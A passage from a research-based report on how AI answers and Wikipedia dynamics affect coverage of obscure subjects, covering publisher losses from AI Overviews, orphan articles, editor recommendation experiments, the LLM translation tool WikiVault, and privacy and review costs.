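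Searching in several languages would help with the Ethiopian town whose best page is in Amharic, but for obscure subjects this is still only a proposal. In one test of paper recommendations, telling a model to ignore prestige removed only part of its preference for famous work. Search systems can also favour documents about common subjects. Badhe and colleagues add that a search company can change the information available to an assistant by changing which pages it indexes. Dropping one small site could leave an assistant with no information on a subject.

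Experts can check answers before they reach users, as some systems in law and medicine already require, but people with rare knowledge are hard to find. For Maricopa, the experts would probably be the same few people who maintain the dictionary, and correcting a company's model would take time from their own work.

### Link 3: links, opt-outs and payment

Citing a page in an AI Overview gives it credit but few readers, since people rarely click the links. Experimental evidence instead supports leaving out the Overview, as Agarwal and Sen's browser extension did. Google already withholds Overviews on some sensitive or fast-changing topics, as Xu and colleagues describe. It could in principle do the same where only one good page exists, though someone would have to identify those cases.

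Publishers' complaints are mostly about money. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that Google's AI Overviews cite, so a lost visit often means lost income, while Google's advertisements still appear alongside the Overviews. In a survey of premium publishers that they cite, the median fall in visits from Google was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have targeted AI Overviews, and US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers in antitrust proceedings.

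Regulators could require Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers without leaving ordinary search. On a widely covered subject, one publisher's opt-out would change the answer little, since the model could use another page. If the Maricopa dictionary opted out, the model might have to rely on its own weak knowledge. The dictionary would gain if students then clicked through to it, but lose if they accepted the poorer answer.

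The Reddit comparison is the nearest thing to a test, and in it the communities that Google barred from Overviews did worse than the rest. Those communities did not choose to be excluded, but the result gives reason to doubt that exclusion protects a small source.

Paying publishers by use would probably favour large ones. If a company paid one cent each time an AI answer cited a page, for example, a page cited 20 times a month would earn $2.40 a year and take more than 40 years to recover the $100 that Thompson and Hanley paid for a Wikipedia article. A flat grant to the people who maintain a dictionary would suit obscure subjects better, but someone would have to decide which dictionaries should get one.

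### Links inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers can bring readers to an obscure article by linking to it from other articles. In *Orphan Articles*, Arora, West and Gerlach (2023) found that 8.8 million articles, 14.7% of the total across 319 language editions, had no links from other articles in the same edition. These orphans made up at least 30% of articles in more than 100 editions and 78% in Egyptian Arabic. In the English edition, women were the subjects of 19% of all biographies but 29% of orphaned ones.

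Arora and colleagues compared 36,707 orphan articles that gained incoming links in November 2022 with versions of the same articles in other languages that remained orphans. Over the next three months, views of the linked articles rose by 6.5% relative to the comparison group, and only visits from other Wikipedia pages increased significantly. Four-fifths of the linked articles had gained just one link. Views of articles that lost their last incoming link fell by 13%, which makes it less likely that a rise in readers had prompted editors to add the links.

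These percentages apply to small view counts, so an article with 20 views a month would gain about one. Views rose significantly in 25 of the 120 language editions with enough data and fell significantly in eight. Arora and colleagues could not tell whether the extra views were new or came at the expense of other articles. Because the gain comes from people already reading Wikipedia, it should shrink if AI answers keep people from visiting the site.

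Editors were adding links to about 35,000 of Wikipedia's orphans, the articles that no other article links to, each month. At that rate, clearing the existing orphans would take about 20 years, even if nobody created new ones. The tool editors used to find places for links had suggestions for only 18% of orphans. Arora and colleagues built a tool that checks which articles link to the same subject in other languages, and it had suggestions for 62%. Their tool can't help with a village that only one language edition covers.

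### Link 4: asking people to write

Wulczyn, West and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation*, tested whether suggesting a missing article to editors is enough to get it written. They listed the 300,000 most important English articles that French Wikipedia lacked and divided these articles at random into three groups. In June 2015 they emailed 12,040 French editors who knew English. Half received five suggestions that matched their earlier editing, and the other half received five chosen at random.

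| Missing articles | Number | Created within a month (Wulczyn and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested to an editor with matching interests | 30,055 | 1.05% |
| Suggested to a random editor | 30,145 | 0.59% |
| Not suggested | 100,000 | 0.32% |

Without the emails to editors with matching interests, about 97 of their articles would still have appeared, at the 0.32% rate. They produced 316, so the emails led to about 219 extra articles, or one for every 27 people contacted. Quality did not seem to suffer. Within three months, Wikipedia's editors had deleted 6.1% of the articles written in response to the emails, compared with 27.5% of all new French articles from the month after the experiment.

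The experiment is weaker evidence about obscure subjects, because Wulczyn and colleagues defined importance as the number of readers an article would probably attract. A Maricopa article would rank low. A different ranking could put neglected subjects first, but editors might then be less willing to write the articles, and fewer people might read them. The method also needs many bilingual editors. The researchers could email thousands of French Wikipedia's editors, whereas Greenlandic Wikipedia had hardly any Greenlandic contributors. The method can also only bring an edition subjects that another edition already covers.

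### Does added text attract more text?

A small investment in new text could start a cycle of growing coverage if that text draws in other writers. Zhu, Walker and Muchnik (2020) report that it does, with lasting increases in both reading and editing. They studied Wikipedia articles that university students in the United States and Canada expanded as coursework. The teaching calendar set the timing of the additions, so news about the subjects is unlikely to have prompted them.

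The fullest account is a doctoral thesis, Zhu (2021), *Bias, inequality, and polarization in modern digital information systems*, which compares 2,766 articles that students expanded in 2016 with the same number of untouched articles of similar age, length and popularity. Over the following six months, the expanded articles had about 12% more views, 3.6 more edits and two more editors each. An article with 6,000 added characters gained about 25% in views if it was fairly new and below the median in popularity, while the gain for a more popular article works out to about 10%.

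Some of the new readers went on to other pages. When students added a link to another article, that article gained about 15% more views on average than articles with older links, and the gain reached 22% for less popular articles. In simulations, expanding groups of interlinked articles brought up to twice as much attention to neglected clusters. On this evidence, a volunteer with time for five articles would do better to write linked ones on Maricopa, its grammar and its related languages than to cover five unconnected subjects.

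However, the articles in this comparison averaged more than 1,500 views a week. The students also didn't choose their articles at random, and matching can't rule out that they picked subjects that were about to attract more interest.

*Externalities in Knowledge Production* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2019) followed the Spanish city pages from the randomised tourism experiment for four years and found that adding text did not lead to further lasting growth. The 90 pages that received about 2,000 extra characters in 2014 were still longer by about the same amount in 2018. They had more edits and more editors in the first two years, but most of the changes were small and altered the text that the researchers had added. The extra edits that Zhu counted over six months could likewise be people correcting and tidying the students' work.

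One volunteer editor made a bigger difference than any multiplier by expanding the French page on Córdoba from 19,426 to 100,702 characters in August 2016. This expansion added almost half as much text as the experiment added to all 90 pages.

Both studies found that added text brings readers, and the city pages also brought tourists. Only one found that it brings writers, and the trial, which did not, has the stronger design and the longer follow-up. A funder can therefore count on the text it pays for, but has little reason to expect further contributions or a volunteer to take over if a paid writer leaves. Paying for text can still be worthwhile, since 93% of the text that Hinnosaar and colleagues added survived into the following year.

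### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

AI can make it much easier to add text to Wikipedia, but the site's volunteers are divided about using it. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation published an AI strategy that included tools to help people translate, adapt and check articles. Two months later, the foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries within days, after editors objected.

A Korean Wikipedia editor, with funding from Wikimedia Korea, built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles while keeping their links, references and formatting. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the tool's first ten months, from May 2025. One of the researchers belongs to Wikimedia Korea. Only 55 people used the tool, most of them experienced editors, but they created 7,607 articles with it, 11% of all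 new articles. Their additions made up 27% of all new text.

Song and colleagues matched 1,767 existing articles that editors had expanded with WikiVault to similar articles not expanded with it, and did the same for 4,360 new articles. The table shows the ratio between the two groups, so 2 means twice as much.

| Time | Length, expanded articles | Views, expanded articles | Length, new articles | Views, new articles (Song and colleagues) |
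|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of the edit or creation | 9.12 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| 1 week later | 4.42 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| 4 weeks later | 2.60 | 1.99 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| 12 weeks later | not measured | not measured | 1.65 | 0.51 |

The ninefold length lasted only for the week of the edit. Trimming can hardly explain the drop, because in the following week the expanded articles were only 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to lose any text. The paper gives no other explanation, so the ninefold figure is best treated with caution. Expanded articles drew extra readers for the full four weeks, but the margin of error at the end runs from 6% more views to almost four times as many. New articles drew extra readers for two weeks, but by the twelfth week they had about half as many readers as their matches.

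Song and colleagues did not measure whether the articles were accurate. The ten users they interviewed checked the output in very different ways. One compared it with the English original and a Google translation, while another usually published immediately and planned to review later. Some relied on the English article's references because they could not get the sources in Korea.

WikiVault moved work from writing to reviewing. Unreviewed translations piled up, and one interviewee put the backlog at 3,366. The editors set up a team to review them, and in February 2026 the community limited each person's daily use of the tool. New articles made with WikiVault were 13.6 percentage points more likely than others to have text removed in their first week.

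WikiVault did little for subjects that English Wikipedia lacks. It can also draft articles from web sources, but drafting accounted for about 1% of its use. When one editor tried this for *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew, the tool found blogs and columns that Wikipedia does not accept, so the editor had to look for other sources. Korean Wikipedia kept producing articles with no English counterpart at about the same rate as before, so there is no sign that translation displaced local subjects. But the people writing about them gained little from the tool, and one travelled to Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and material in person.

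### Link 5: keeping the record usable

WikiVault automatically tags the edits that people make with it. A developer could use the tags to leave unreviewed translations out of the training text or give them less weight, which isn't possible with untagged text pasted from an ordinary chatbot. Song and colleagues also used the tags to trace the tool's effects. They report no developer using the tags to filter or weight training text, and people can avoid the tags.

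Orphaned articles are less of a problem at this link than at link 3, because a developer who downloads a whole Wikipedia edition gets its orphaned articles too. The next model can therefore learn from a page that hardly any readers find, although it may not retain much from a single page.

### What the remedies cost

Some communities want to decide who may use recordings of their language and for what, a principle called data sovereignty. They may consider certain stories unsuitable for outsiders, or object to a company selling a product that their elders' speech made possible. Such control is hard to keep once a model has been trained on the recordings, because the company can't simply remove them from the finished model. If an assistant instead fetches the material from an archive that the community runs, the community can change the terms of use or close the archive. Badhe and colleagues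 also ask whether rare knowledge belongs in a model's weights or in outside collections with their own rules. A community archive could also supply the kind of local system that did better than a single global one in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory.

The risk to private people is harder to avoid. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that models are most likely to repeat rare training examples word for word. An address that appears once on an old web page is rare text, just as a Maricopa verb is, so methods that help a model remember rare facts, such as repeating them in the training text, also raise the risk that it will reveal personal details.

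Obscurity protects some people. Someone who has left a violent partner, or who was in the local news once for a minor offence, is better off if an assistant has never heard of them. Retrieval can also expose them, since an assistant can gather scattered pages about a person faster than a neighbour could. Remedies that target languages, places and published work avoid most of this danger, whereas those that boost everything rare cover private citizens as well as little-known poets.

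Text that is easy to produce also does harm if nobody checks it. As an invented example, suppose each translated article contains three errors and an edition's volunteers can review 20 articles a month. If people add 20 a month, the volunteers can keep up. If a tool raises that to 200, the 180 unchecked articles leave 540 new errors online each month, and the next translation model may learn from them, as could happen with the faulty articles in Greenlandic. About 5,800 people edit Korean Wikipedia in a typical month, and they still fell behind 55 users of one tool. A daily limit for each person would not be enough in an edition with a single reviewer, because one enthusiastic translator could add articles faster than the reviewer could check them.
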